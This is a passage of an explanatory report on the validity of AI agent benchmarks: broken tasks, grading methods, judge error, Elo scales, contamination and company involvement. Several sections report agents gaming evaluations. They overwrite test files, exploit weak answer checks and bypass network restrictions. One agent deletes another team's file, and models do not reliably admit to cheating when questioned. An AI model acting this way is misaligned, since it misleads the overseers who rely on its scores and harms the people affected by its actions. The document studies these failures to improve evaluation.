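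The share of tasks that are broken after review also depends on the share that were broken before it. If 5% of drafts are broken, and reviewers miss a quarter of those but accept every sound draft, about 1.3% of the accepted tasks are broken. But if authors keep only the drafts that a strong model fails, half of those may be broken, and the same reviewers would leave about 20% of the accepted tasks broken. At least 16.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are known to be broken, although the share before review is uncertain.

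A team that has the budget for three reviews per task would probably do better to have two experts read the task and one solve it than to have all three read it. If the tasks take days, experts could solve a random sample, and the team could publish the number of defects they find. Strong models can also serve as cheap solvers. When several of them keep failing the same task, an expert should check whether the task is at fault, much as OpenAI did. Experts should also inspect some of the work that passed, because checking only failures won't reveal a test that accepts bad work.

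## When a pass means the work was done

A well-written task can still produce a wrong score if the grading method misjudges the deliverable. Benchmark teams use four main methods: running automatic tests, comparing the result with a reference solution, having a model apply a rubric, and asking experts to choose between deliverables without knowing who made them. Tests and reference comparisons cost little and are repeatable, but they can pass or fail work for reasons a client wouldn't care about. Rubrics and expert comparisons handle open-ended work better, but their results depend more on the judge.

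### Automatic tests

An automatic test runs the deliverable, or inspects what the agent changed, and checks for particular results. It covers only the cases its author thought of. For example, the ReLU function, common in neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the tests contain only negative numbers, a program that always outputs zero will pass.

KernelBench has a subtler version of this fault. Its agents write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The tests run each kernel on random numbers and compare its output with a trusted program's. The numbers change from test to test, but the data's shape and layout in memory stay the same, so a kernel that works only for that shape and layout can pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined a set of published kernels and found that the benchmark overstated the share of correct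 ones by about 31 percentage points.

The audits of SWE-bench Verified showed that tests can also reject correct work. Some tests start doing so only after the benchmark is published. In OSWorld, where agents operate a computer, 13 of the 46 browser tasks broke because websites had changed their layouts, addresses or functions. This made one leading agent's score on those tasks 28 points too low.

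Even a small error rate can make a ranking wrong. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified without a correct fix. As a result, 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong, presumably because the leading agents had very similar scores.

### Comparison with a reference solution

When a task has a known answer, a script can compare the agent's answer with it. An exact comparison would fail a banker who replied "32.38x" to the Kenvue request instead of "32.38". A script that only checks whether the reply contains "32.38" avoids that problem, but it would also pass "the ratio is not 32.38". In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks had this weakness, so an agent could pass them by pasting the whole database into its reply.

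Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a sensible compromise for grading a data analysis benchmark. A script passes any answer that equals the reference number at the requested precision. The script never fails an answer, and it leaves every unclear case to a model judge.

The reference can also be an end state, such as what an airline's database should contain once the agent has finished. In τ-bench, 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks are impossible requests. The correct final database for these tasks is the original one, so an agent that does nothing passes.

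The 38% overestimate of performance that Zhu and colleagues report applies only to an agent that does nothing. An agent that looks up the ticket rules and declines the request deserves to pass. To tell the two apart, the script would also have to check what the agent told the customer.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

These findings come from a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, who tried to give benchmark teams a way to check task validity and outcome validity. They collected 17 benchmarks that leading AI companies used or that had won awards at academic conferences. They combined known problems with these benchmarks, advice from fields such as software testing, and their own experience into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. It has 43 checks: 10 on task validity, 20 on outcome validity and 13 on reporting the benchmark's limits and results.

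They then applied it to ten of the benchmarks, giving one point for each applicable check a benchmark met, and ran experiments to measure the faults they found. Seven of the ten had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and none met every reporting check. The worst result was for SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. Agents could overwrite the files that held the tests and score 100% without doing any of the jobs.

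The checklist is more useful for finding faults than for ranking benchmarks. The website *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues built for the study, lists overall scores of 61.3 for SWE-Lancer and 60.3 for SWE-bench Verified. The overall score is the average of the scores for the checklist's three parts. Every check within a part counts equally, so a fault that makes a benchmark's results worthless lowers the score no more than a minor omission in the same part.

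Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One kind of attack makes a database pause when a guess about its contents is right, so the attacker can learn the contents from the delays. CVE-Bench gave credit whenever the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the command never ran. This inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

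In another attack, the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden server. Agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the team suspected a bug, and it found that the agents could contact the server directly. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10%. The study's headline figure, a 33% cut in overestimation, is in percentage points and is probably 32.5 rounded up.

These two CVE-Bench faults are the only ones Zhu and colleagues report having fixed. Anyone who sees a score from one of the ten benchmarks they assessed should check which version of the benchmark produced it and whether the maintainers have changed the scoring. A repair can leave the tasks unchanged. Terminal-Bench 4.1, for example, has the same 66 tasks as version 4.0 but updated scoring programs.

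### Rubrics and model judges

When the work is a memo or a financial model, no script can decide whether a paragraph identifies the main risk in a deal. A language model judges such questions against a rubric, and it can be wrong about any criterion.

To find out how often this happens, Vidgen and colleagues collected three models' work on 60 APEX-Agents tasks, which have 249 criteria in total. Without seeing the judge's marks, experts marked each model's work against every criterion, for a total of 747 marks.

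| | Judge: met | Judge: not met |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: met | 208 | 4 |
| Experts: not met | 7 | 528 |

The judge agreed with the experts 98.5% of the time. It wrongly failed 4 of the 212 criteria the work had met (1.9%) and wrongly passed 7 of the 535 it had not met (1.3%).

These error rates look negligible, but an agent in APEX-Agents has to meet every criterion, and the tasks have about four each. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it marks a fully correct deliverable as a failure is

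1 − (208/212)⁴ ≈ 7.3%

If a task has ten criteria, the maximum, the judge has about a 17% chance of wrongly failing a deliverable that meets them all. Wrong passes are much rarer. A deliverable that misses one of four criteria passes only if the judge wrongly passes that criterion and marks the other three correctly, which happens about 1.2% of the time.

These errors matter more as agents improve. Suppose every task has four criteria and every failed deliverable misses just one. An agent that completed 25% of the tasks would score about 24%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel out. An agent that completed 95% would score about 88%, and one that completed them all would score about 93%.

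The 7.3% is a rough estimate because it rests on only four errors. A 95% confidence interval for the 1.9% runs from about 0.7% to 4.7%, which gives a range of roughly 3% to 18% for a four-criterion deliverable. The errors are probably not independent either. If they cluster in a few oddly presented deliverables, fewer correct deliverables will fail.

There is good evidence that the judge's errors depend on the deliverable. Vidgen and colleagues also ran the judge on the experts' reference solutions to all 480 tasks. At a 1.9% error rate, it would have been expected to wrongly fail about 37 of the roughly 1,950 criteria, but it made no mistakes. The same experts had written the solutions and the rubrics, so the wording probably matched closely. Correct work is therefore at risk of a wrong fail mainly when it is phrased or organised differently from the experts' solutions.

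Mercor has since revised the judge, so these rates do not apply to the latest APEX-Agents scores. Changing the judge can affect some models more than others. When Artificial Analysis (2026) moved several of its checks to a newer grading model in August, most models' overall index scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's rose by 2.7.

### All-or-nothing or partial credit

In the original APEX-Agents results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0%, the share of tasks on which it met every criterion. On average it met 39.5% of the criteria in a task, which suggests that although it usually failed, it often did part of the job.

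All-or-nothing scoring makes sense if every criterion is essential. A share purchase agreement with the right parties, price and date but the wrong liability cap meets three of four criteria, yet it may leave the client worse off than having no draft. Partial credit would also reward an agent for meeting the easy criteria in every task, even if it never met the hard one.

However, all-or-nothing scores depend heavily on how many criteria the author wrote. In GDP.pdf, a benchmark of questions about long professional documents, 100 tasks have 1,275 criteria in total. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the best model, GPT-6 Astra, passed 33.2% of attempts. If criteria were independent and each task had 13, a model could get that score by meeting about 92% of them. A reader who saw only the 33.2% might think the model was bad at reading documents.

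Long rubrics also need far more accurate judges. Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, in which the median task has 55 criteria. At the judge error rate from APEX-Agents, a perfect deliverable would have about a 35% chance of passing all 55. Artificial Analysis uses three judges, whose accuracy may be much better, and reports the share of judges that passed a deliverable on every criterion. It also reports how many deliverables missed only one or two criteria, which makes the strict score easier to interpret.

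The choice between the two methods does not always affect the ranking. The eight agents in the original APEX-Agents results rank in the same order by average share of criteria met as by tasks fully passed, although the choice of method changes how capable they all look.

Some benchmarks combine the methods. AutomationBench, which tests agents on office software, separates the objectives an agent should achieve from the guardrails it must not break. In Artificial Analysis's version, an agent gets credit for the share of objectives it achieves, but scores zero on the task if it breaks any guardrail. A manager would judge the work in much the same way, since a missing detail is easy to add but an email to the wrong client cannot be taken back.

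A bank that plans to use an agent's work without checking it should look at the all-or-nothing score, provided the rubric contains only essential criteria. If its analysts will finish whatever the agent starts, partial credit is more informative, although it doesn't show how long finishing will take. Benchmark teams have both figures and could easily publish them.

### Blind comparison by experts

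GDPval bases its main results on expert rankings instead of rubrics. An expert from the relevant occupation sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables. For each model, Patwardhan and colleagues collected three attempts at each of the 220 public tasks and had three experts grade each attempt against a professional's version, for a total of 1,980 comparisons.

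An expert can tell, without a list of criteria, that a report's main finding is easy to miss or that a nurse could not follow a care plan. The expert can also give credit for a good approach that nobody anticipated, which a rubric might not cover.

The grading was not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. An expert who recognised a model's style might have marked that model's work up or down, and it is hard to know how often this happened.

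The result also depends on the quality of the professional's version. If that version is poor, a model can win with work that no client would accept. The published figure also depends on whether ties are counted. Epoch AI's chart of GDPval results shows only outright wins by default, with an option to include ties. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons, so counting only wins would give a lower figure.

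Results depend on presentation as well as substance. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 48% for slides but only 14% for plain text. This gap could have causes other than formatting, because slides and plain text come from different kinds of task. But when Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to check its work and inspect the layout, the black squares that had spoiled over half of its PDFs disappeared, and its win rate rose by about 5 percentage points.

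Experts are right to penalise black squares in a PDF, because clients care about them. But a rubric is more useful for finding out whether an agent's figures are correct.

### Disagreement among experts

GDPval's graders agreed with each other only about 71% of the time. To calculate this, Patwardhan and colleagues score a preference for the model's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the professional's as 0. If H₁ and H₂ are two experts' scores for the same deliverable, their agreement is

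agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

The unrounded agreement figure is 70.8%. Graders who picked a winner at random would score 50%, or about 56% if they also called a tie a third of the time. The experts were clearly responding to something in the work, but they were far from unanimous.

One explanation for the experts' disagreement is that they share a standard and sometimes misapply it. If one deliverable is always better and there are no ties, experts who each identify it 82% of the time would agree about 71% of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92% of the time, so hiring more graders would bring the result close to the truth.

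The other explanation is that professionals want different things. If 82% of accountants prefer a short memo and 18% a detailed one, two accountants picked at random will again agree about 71% of the time. Neither side would be wrong, and adding graders would only measure the split more precisely.

A team cannot distinguish these explanations using the agreement rate alone, but it could learn more by having experts grade the same pair again some weeks later. If they often reversed their own verdicts, carelessness or close calls would explain much of the disagreement. If they stuck to their verdicts, they probably have different standards.

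Both probably contribute. A tax calculation has a right answer, and an expert who prefers the wrong one has made a mistake. But we have no reason to expect a sales presentation to have a single right structure. A GDPval win rate is therefore better understood as how often professionals prefer the model's work than as the share of tasks the model did correctly.

Experts may also agree more about whether work is usable than the figure suggests. Two bankers can prefer different memos and still be willing to send either to a client. A score meant to show that work was done should be based on whether experts judge the work usable, which is closer to what evaluators decide in the Remote Labor Index.

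OpenAI also trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5, which agreed with experts 65.7% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this is only five percentage points below how often experts agreed with each other. Guessing would give 50%, however, so the grader beats chance by 15.7 points, about three-quarters of the experts' 20.8. The grader agreed with experts less often when judging strong OpenAI models, possibly because models tend to favour their own work. It also could not reliably grade 12 of the 220 tasks, some because they needed internet access or software it did not have.

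### GDPval-AA and Elo ratings

Each comparison takes an expert more than an hour, so grading every new model this way is slow and expensive. Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, which uses the same 220 public tasks but replaces the experts with model judges. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* describes an early version with a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro. The current version draws a judge for each comparison from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.

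The judge receives the task, the reference files and two models' submissions in random order, and decides which responds better. Artificial Analysis then converts the results into Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. In its standard form, if R_A and R_B are the ratings of models A and B, the expected share of comparisons that A wins, with ties as half-wins, is

P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

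A model has a predicted 50% chance of beating a model with the same rating, 76% with a lead of 200 points, and 91% with a lead of 400. These predictions depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would not change them. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix one rating by choice.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) set human performance at 1,000 in version 2 of GDPval-AA. Artificial Analysis' current leaderboard, on the *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* page, instead fixes the rating of a model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1,600 and shows no rating for human work.

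A reader who missed the change could badly misread the scores. Claude Fable 5.1, at one of its settings, is rated 1,741. If human work were set at 1,000, that rating would mean the model was expected to beat professionals 98.6% of the time. On the current scale, it means the model is expected to beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 69% of the time.

Even the older scale probably exaggerated how far models were ahead of people. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,531 in June, which implies that it beat human work 95.5% of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that it won or tied 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, which corresponds to a rating of only about 1,300. If experts graded those comparisons, as they did in the original paper, they judged the model much less favorably than its June rating implies. The gap between the two ratings is wider if there were any ties, because OpenAI's figure counts a tie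 as a full success and Elo counts it as half.

The gap may exist because GPT-5.5 did better in Artificial Analysis's harness than in OpenAI's, or because the judges prefer the way models write. Comparing judges from three companies would not correct a preference they all share.

The way ratings are calculated may also have contributed. After an initial phase, Artificial Analysis mostly pairs models with similar ratings, because close contests are the most informative. If it treated human work in the same way, a strong model's work would seldom have been compared directly with a professional's. Its predicted win rate against professionals would instead be inferred from its wins over weaker models that had beaten them. This inference works if quality is a single scale, but if professionals are better at judgement and models at polish, it can predict a near-certain win that experts would not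 confirm.

The current version also estimates how reliable each judge is and adjusts the ratings accordingly. This makes it harder to convert a rating into the share of comparisons a model won, or to work out where people would rank on the new scale.

GDPval-AA can still help in choosing between models, although small leads mean little. The top three models are rated 1,866, 1,857 and 1,856, each with a margin of error of about 26 points. But the ratings are weak evidence that a model does better work than a professional. To test that claim, Artificial Analysis could have both experts and its model judges grade the same pairs of human and AI deliverables, and publish how often the judges favoured the AI's work when the experts did not.

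## When the agent did not earn the score

An agent can give the right answer, and be marked correctly, without having done the work. An agent that replies 32.38 to the Kenvue request may have worked out the ratio from the files, or the published solution may have been in its model's training data. The reply is the same in both cases, so the judge can't tell which happened. The difference matters to a bank because its own questions have no published solutions.

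### Contamination, cheating and tuning

Contamination happens before the test, when a benchmark's tasks or solutions get into a model's training data. This is often unintentional, because companies train models on large parts of the public web. Cheating happens during the test, when an agent passes without doing the task. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses the word for shortcuts that break a task's rules or go outside its scope, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

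An agent that searches the web while researching a question may find a page containing the benchmark's answer. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats this as contamination during the run. The agent may have broken no rule, but its pass is weak evidence of how it would do on a question nobody has answered online.

Developers also tune their agents to familiar tests, which is often legitimate. Suppose a company notices that its agent fails banking tasks because it opens the first spreadsheet it finds, and changes the harness so that the agent lists every file first. The score rises, and the agent should also do better in a real bank's folders. Teaching the agent the phrasing that one judge prefers would also raise the score, but it wouldn't make the agent more useful to the bank.

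Researchers don't agree on when tuning becomes contamination. Sun and colleagues count optimisation for specific tasks as contamination, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes exposure through repeated development cycles. The best practical check is whether the improvement carries over to new tasks of the same kind.

### OpenAI's test for memorised answers

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, citing contamination as well as flawed tests. It first saw signs of contamination when its own model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, from the web toolkit Django, the tests require a new option called "edit_only" that the problem description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that Django might have added such an option around version 4.1 or 4.2.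 The task is set before that release, so an engineer working from the description and the code would have had no reason to know about the option.

An agent could pass an ordinary task through skill or memory. When the task leaves out a detail the agent needs, skill helps much less, so a pass suggests memory or a lucky guess. An agent could plausibly guess some of these details because programmers follow naming conventions, but 31 such passes are harder to explain as guesses.

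OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem in the benchmark. GPT-5 had each problem's identifier, description, original fix and tests. Over 15 turns, it varied its instructions, its questions and the opening words of the other model's reply, based on what had worked so far. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the reply contained. When the evidence of contamination looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much.

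All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Given a fragment of a problem description, GPT-5.2 wrote out the original fix to Django's login code. Opus 4.5 gave the names of the file and function involved in a fix to Astropy, an astronomy library, and reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the description and the fix.

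The Gemini example is more convincing than the GPT-5.2 one, because the identifier is just a project name and a number. GPT-5.2 received a fragment about avoiding a database query when the username is missing, and a competent programmer could guess most of the repair from that. But GPT-5.2 also included the original's check for a missing password, which is stronger evidence because the fragment did not mention it.

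When a model recites details that nobody gave it, the text was almost certainly in its training data. But the test can't show where the model encountered it. SWE-bench's repairs are part of public code, so a model could have learned them without seeing the benchmark. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) makes the general point that signs of memorisation do not identify how the information became available.

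The test also doesn't measure how much contamination raised a score. OpenAI found that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, but a model may have memorized a fix that it could have written anyway.

A clean result would prove even less, since a model may have learned enough from a text to help it pass but not enough to recite it. Other methods can also miss text that a model has trained on. *Excess Separability* (2026) cites a detector that examines a model's internal activity. On text that had appeared in training once or twice, the detector scored 54.0 and 51.9, where guessing would score 50.

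### How often agents cheat

In April 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, obtained perfect or near-perfect scores on several leading agent benchmarks without solving any tasks, as Buntz reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (2026). This showed that the benchmarks could be exploited, but not how often agents cheat when they are only asked to do the tasks.

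Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports cheating rates for 20 models. The cheating rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

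Claude Opus 5.5's rate, also 4.1%, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so small differences between these rates mean little. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be due to chance, but these rates come from Gray Swan's scenarios. They don't show that 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's passes on other benchmarks are false.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study at Scale AI, examined 3,810 passing runs on established benchmarks. The researchers confirmed a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited a weakness and that this was relevant to its grade. On the SWE-Bench Pro tasks they compared, they found violations on 24% of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for Fable 5 and 11% for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, the rate was 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra. The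 newer models may have behaved better, but the agents did not all have the same access to the internet and to old versions of the code, so some of the drop may come from stricter setups.

### How cheating changes a ranking

If every agent cheated equally often, scores would be too high but the order could still be right. Suppose an agent honestly completes a share s of the tasks and gets a pass by cheating on a share c of the rest. Then

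score = s + (1 − s)c

An agent that honestly completes 60% of the tasks and cheats on 1% of the rest scores 60.4%. One that honestly completes 45% and cheats on half of the rest scores 72.5%. The second agent scores about 12 points higher, although the first would complete more work for a bank.

An agent that stops cheating can fall in the ranking. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer of the compared SWE-Bench Pro tasks than Fable 5, and Luo and colleagues had found violations in Fable 5's passes on 12 of those 13 tasks.

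*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports similar results for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% without cheating. The difference varied widely between models. In the full paper, GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks but only two without cheating, while Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19, eight of them without cheating. A model that passed nine tasks, all without cheating, would rank below both, despite having more legitimate passes than either.

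An evaluator that finds cheating still has to decide how to count it. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, estimates how long a的software task would take a human if a model completes tasks of that length half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success. Leaving out the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. The lowest would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

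Counting cheating as failure is the safest choice for someone deciding whether to rely on an agent, although it may understate what the agent could do if it had no shortcut. Leaving out runs where the agent cheated removed all the data for several of METR's long tasks, which were the most informative for a strong model.

### Reading the records of runs

The easiest defence is to tell agents not to cheat. In Kouremetis's study, the strictest instructions reduced the share of tasks on which models tried to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and the instructions made some models cheat more.

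The tester can also read the record of what the agent did. AISI does this by hand for all the capability evaluations it publishes, and says that this delays its results. Testers can't rely on asking the model instead, because when AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not reliably admit to them and described the behaviour as wrong less than half the time.

Automatic readers are faster. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), one flagged 10 of 11 runs in which a benchmark's own auditors had found cheating, and missed the other because the relevant script was not in the record. Automatic readers can also raise false alarms, which take time to check. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, looked for copied answers, reviewed every alert it had retained and judged them all false.

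Human reviewers do not always agree on whether an agent earned its pass. When two of the Scale AI researchers independently labelled 39 passing runs as legitimate or unearned, they agreed on 34. Much of that agreement could be chance, because nearly all the runs fell into one category (kappa was 0.25). Estimates also vary between audits. Kouremetis notes that earlier audits of Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs, while his own study found it in 37.1% of passes. The models and conditions differed too, so stricter reading probably explains only part of the gap.

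### Marker strings and held-out tasks

Reading records is a weak check for contamination, because a model can reproduce an answer from its training data without leaving a sign of it in the record. One defence is to put a canary string, a unique run of random characters, in every benchmark file. Developers can then search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it.

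Adding the string takes almost no effort, but it works only if developers filter out text that contains it, and a blog post that quotes a task without the string will get through. It also fails for tasks taken from public sources. Django's code does not contain SWE-bench's string, so a developer could remove every copy of the benchmark and still train on the fixes its tasks ask for.

Held-out tasks, which the benchmark team keeps private, give stronger protection. Agents' Last Exam makes only 150 of its 1,490 tasks public. Sun and colleagues also plan to rotate tasks by periodically making private ones public and retiring old public ones. The 1,017 private tasks that have passed quality control could replace the whole public set six times before the team would need new ones. Each rotation changes the tasks, so the team would have to rerun older agents to compare them fairly with newer ones.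 Sun and colleagues report that a leading agent costs $3 to $10 per task, so running 150 tasks would cost roughly $450 to $1,500 per agent.

Private tasks can also help detect contamination, because a model that has memorised the public tasks should do worse on the private ones. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) tested three agents on 41 public cases and 41 newly generated ones. Each agent did at least as well on the new cases, showing no sign of contamination, although the new cases may have been slightly easier. *Excess Separability* recommends choosing the private tasks at random when a benchmark is first released, so that a difference in difficulty cannot explain a later gap in scores.

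Even then, only a large gap between the public and private scores is convincing. For an agent that passes about 24% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a difference of up to seven percentage points between the 150 public tasks and the 1,017 private ones could easily be due to chance.

Private tasks can leak as soon as someone uses them. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) points out that to test a model that runs on a company's servers, an evaluator normally has to send the company the tasks in readable form. The evaluator then depends on the company's promise not to keep them. The paper's solution is to encrypt both the tasks and the model and send them to secure hardware, so that neither side sees the other's property. In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced what Google DeepMind called the first such test of a proprietary model. This kind of test requires special hardware and the company's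 cooperation.

Developers can also learn about a private test from its scores. Suppose a team submits 20 versions of an agent, each with an even chance of passing each of 150 private tasks. The best of the 20 will score about 58% on average, by luck alone. The standard defence, according to *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026), is to limit how often a team may submit. Such limits also slow down honest developers.

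### Who can check a secret test

OpenAI's reviewers could find the flawed problems in SWE-bench Verified because they could read the problems and their tests. If a private benchmark had similar flaws, outsiders might never find out. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* argues that secret tasks are harder to review and trust, and that their results mean less to readers who don't know what the test contains. Gray Swan, for example, publishes cheating rates for each model and environment but keeps the test items private, so outsiders can't check whether everything it counts as cheating is cheating.

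Publishing a sample of the tasks helps outsiders judge the rest. Anyone can inspect the 150 public tasks in Agents' Last Exam, and the number of faults they find is a fair guide to the private tasks if both sets went through the same review. A team could also keep its tasks secret until it has tested every agent and then publish them all, but it would need a new set for the next round.

Another proposal is to let a trusted third party see what the public can't. *Thoughts on causal isolation of AI evaluation benchmarks* suggests an outside auditor, and *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* suggests that independent organisations run companies' private tests on a wider range of models. It is hard to keep these organisations independent when AI companies are their natural customers. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers, according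 to Faisal. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that no evaluator should depend on a single funder or give AI companies seats on its board.

An auditor could check a random sample of the private tasks rather than all of them. If experts solved 60 of these tasks from scratch and found none broken, the auditor could be 95% confident that less than about 5% of the private tasks were broken. The auditor would have to draw the sample, because the benchmark team could pick the tasks it had checked most carefully.

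## What part companies play

When a test is secret, readers of its results have to trust whoever keeps it, which is often a company with something to sell. Companies also give money, data and experts to benchmarks that other organisations publish. Announcements tend to call all of these arrangements "partnerships", although they support very different conclusions about how far to trust the benchmark.

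### What company involvement can mean

A company can have any of six roles, and sometimes has several at once.

- Former employer: some of the experts used to work there. This is evidence about the experts, not about the firm.
- Donor: the firm supplies records or shows the team how its staff do a job, which makes it more likely that the tasks are real work.
- Co-designer: the firm helps choose the tasks or decide what counts as correct. Its knowledge then shapes the scoring, but so may its interests.
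- Funder: the firm pays, and may get rights over the tasks in return.
- Publisher: the firm runs the test and releases the scores.
- Evaluated party: the firm's own model or product is one of those tested.

These roles are easy to confuse, as GDPval shows. GDPval names nearly 60 organisations where some of its experts once worked, from Goldman Sachs and Boeing to Kmart and the US Postal Service. Nothing in the paper indicates that Goldman Sachs supplied a file, approved a banking task or even knew about the project. The list also includes Google and Meta, which compete with OpenAI. The paper separately thanks unnamed "vendor partners", which may have done more for the benchmark than any firm on the list.

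In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), the Berkeley researchers said that manufacturers had given them real workflows and data for the benchmark. One workflow starts with a flat blueprint, turns it into a 3D model, simulates where a plastic phone shell might fail under heat, and ends with instructions for a cutting machine. A factory's own blueprint is better evidence of realism than a former employee's memory of one. But the speakers did not name the manufacturers, so outsiders cannot ask them whether the tasks resemble their work.

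Sometimes an announcement names partners without explaining what they contributed. *Introducing the APEX-agents benchmark* (Foody, Nitski and Vidgen, 2025), which Mercor posted evidently unfinished, does this with Harvey, the file-storage company Box and a third partner listed as "tbc". It already calls APEX-Agents the most realistic and comprehensive benchmark of its kind, although the number of experts and the results are still blank.

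### Why confidential records seldom reach a benchmark

Companies usually cannot release the records that would make the most realistic test. A bank's deal folder contains its clients' secrets and its employees' personal details, and the bank could not take it back after publication. Removing the names may not help, because someone in the industry could recognise a deal from its date and size. The bank would also take on the legal risk while AI companies and its competitors got most of the benefit.

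Benchmark teams therefore tend to invent records, use public ones, or keep a private collection that nobody else can see.

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, invented the business records in its benchmark. Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) explain in *CRMArena-Pro* that no business data from widely used platforms are publicly available. They had GPT-4o fill in the structure of Salesforce's own databases, which has 25 linked types of record. This produced 29,101 records for an imaginary company that sells to businesses and 54,569 for one that sells to consumers. The team used 21 hidden variables to create variety and plausible patterns in the data.

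Invented records contain only the patterns that their designers, or the model, put there. A real customer database has duplicate accounts, fields that staff use for the wrong purpose, and notes that only their author understands. Using one well depends largely on knowing which entries to distrust. Huang and colleagues removed duplicates and implausible content. This was sensible quality control, but it probably left the data tidier than any real company's.

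They tested the realism by having experienced professionals each work through five sample requests and then compare the system with those they knew. Among the experts who saw the business-to-business data, 66.7% called it realistic or highly realistic. The figure for the consumer data was 62.3%. Salesforce's *Evaluate LLM Agents for Enterprise Applications with CRMArena-Pro* goes further and calls the test "truly representative of a live enterprise system". The data are public, so a Salesforce customer can compare them with its own records to judge how realistic they are.

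Databricks, which sells software for storing and analysing data, chose public documents instead. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) has 133 questions about 89,000 pages of US Treasury Bulletins published since 1939. The bulletins are naturally messy. Some pages are scans, the tables have nested headings and changing units, and later issues revise earlier figures. Anyone can check an answer against the bulletins.

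The models got little help from any public documents in their training data. They answered fewer than 5% of the questions from memory and fewer than 12% with access to the web. But public documents are also written for different readers than private ones. The Treasury wrote its bulletins for strangers and added footnotes to explain the figures, whereas bankers write the documents in a deal folder for people who already know the background.

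A private collection can stay as realistic as the original. *IBIB* (2026), by employees of the enterprise AI company Iterate.ai, ranks eleven other companies' systems on a private set of documents. It acknowledges that such a set is "unfalsifiable by the reader" and uses a checksum, a digital fingerprint of the files, to detect any change to the documents or reference answers. The checksum can show that every system was given the same test, but not that the test was fair.

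### Who sets the questions and who runs the test

Artificial Analysis divided the work on its *ITBench-AA* (2026) with IBM. Each of the 59 tasks gives an agent a snapshot of a failing computer system, including alerts, logs and a map of how its services connect. The agent has to name the components that caused the failure. It scores zero if it misses any of them. Otherwise, its score is the share of the components it named that were causes, so an agent that names the only cause and one other component gets 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 47%.

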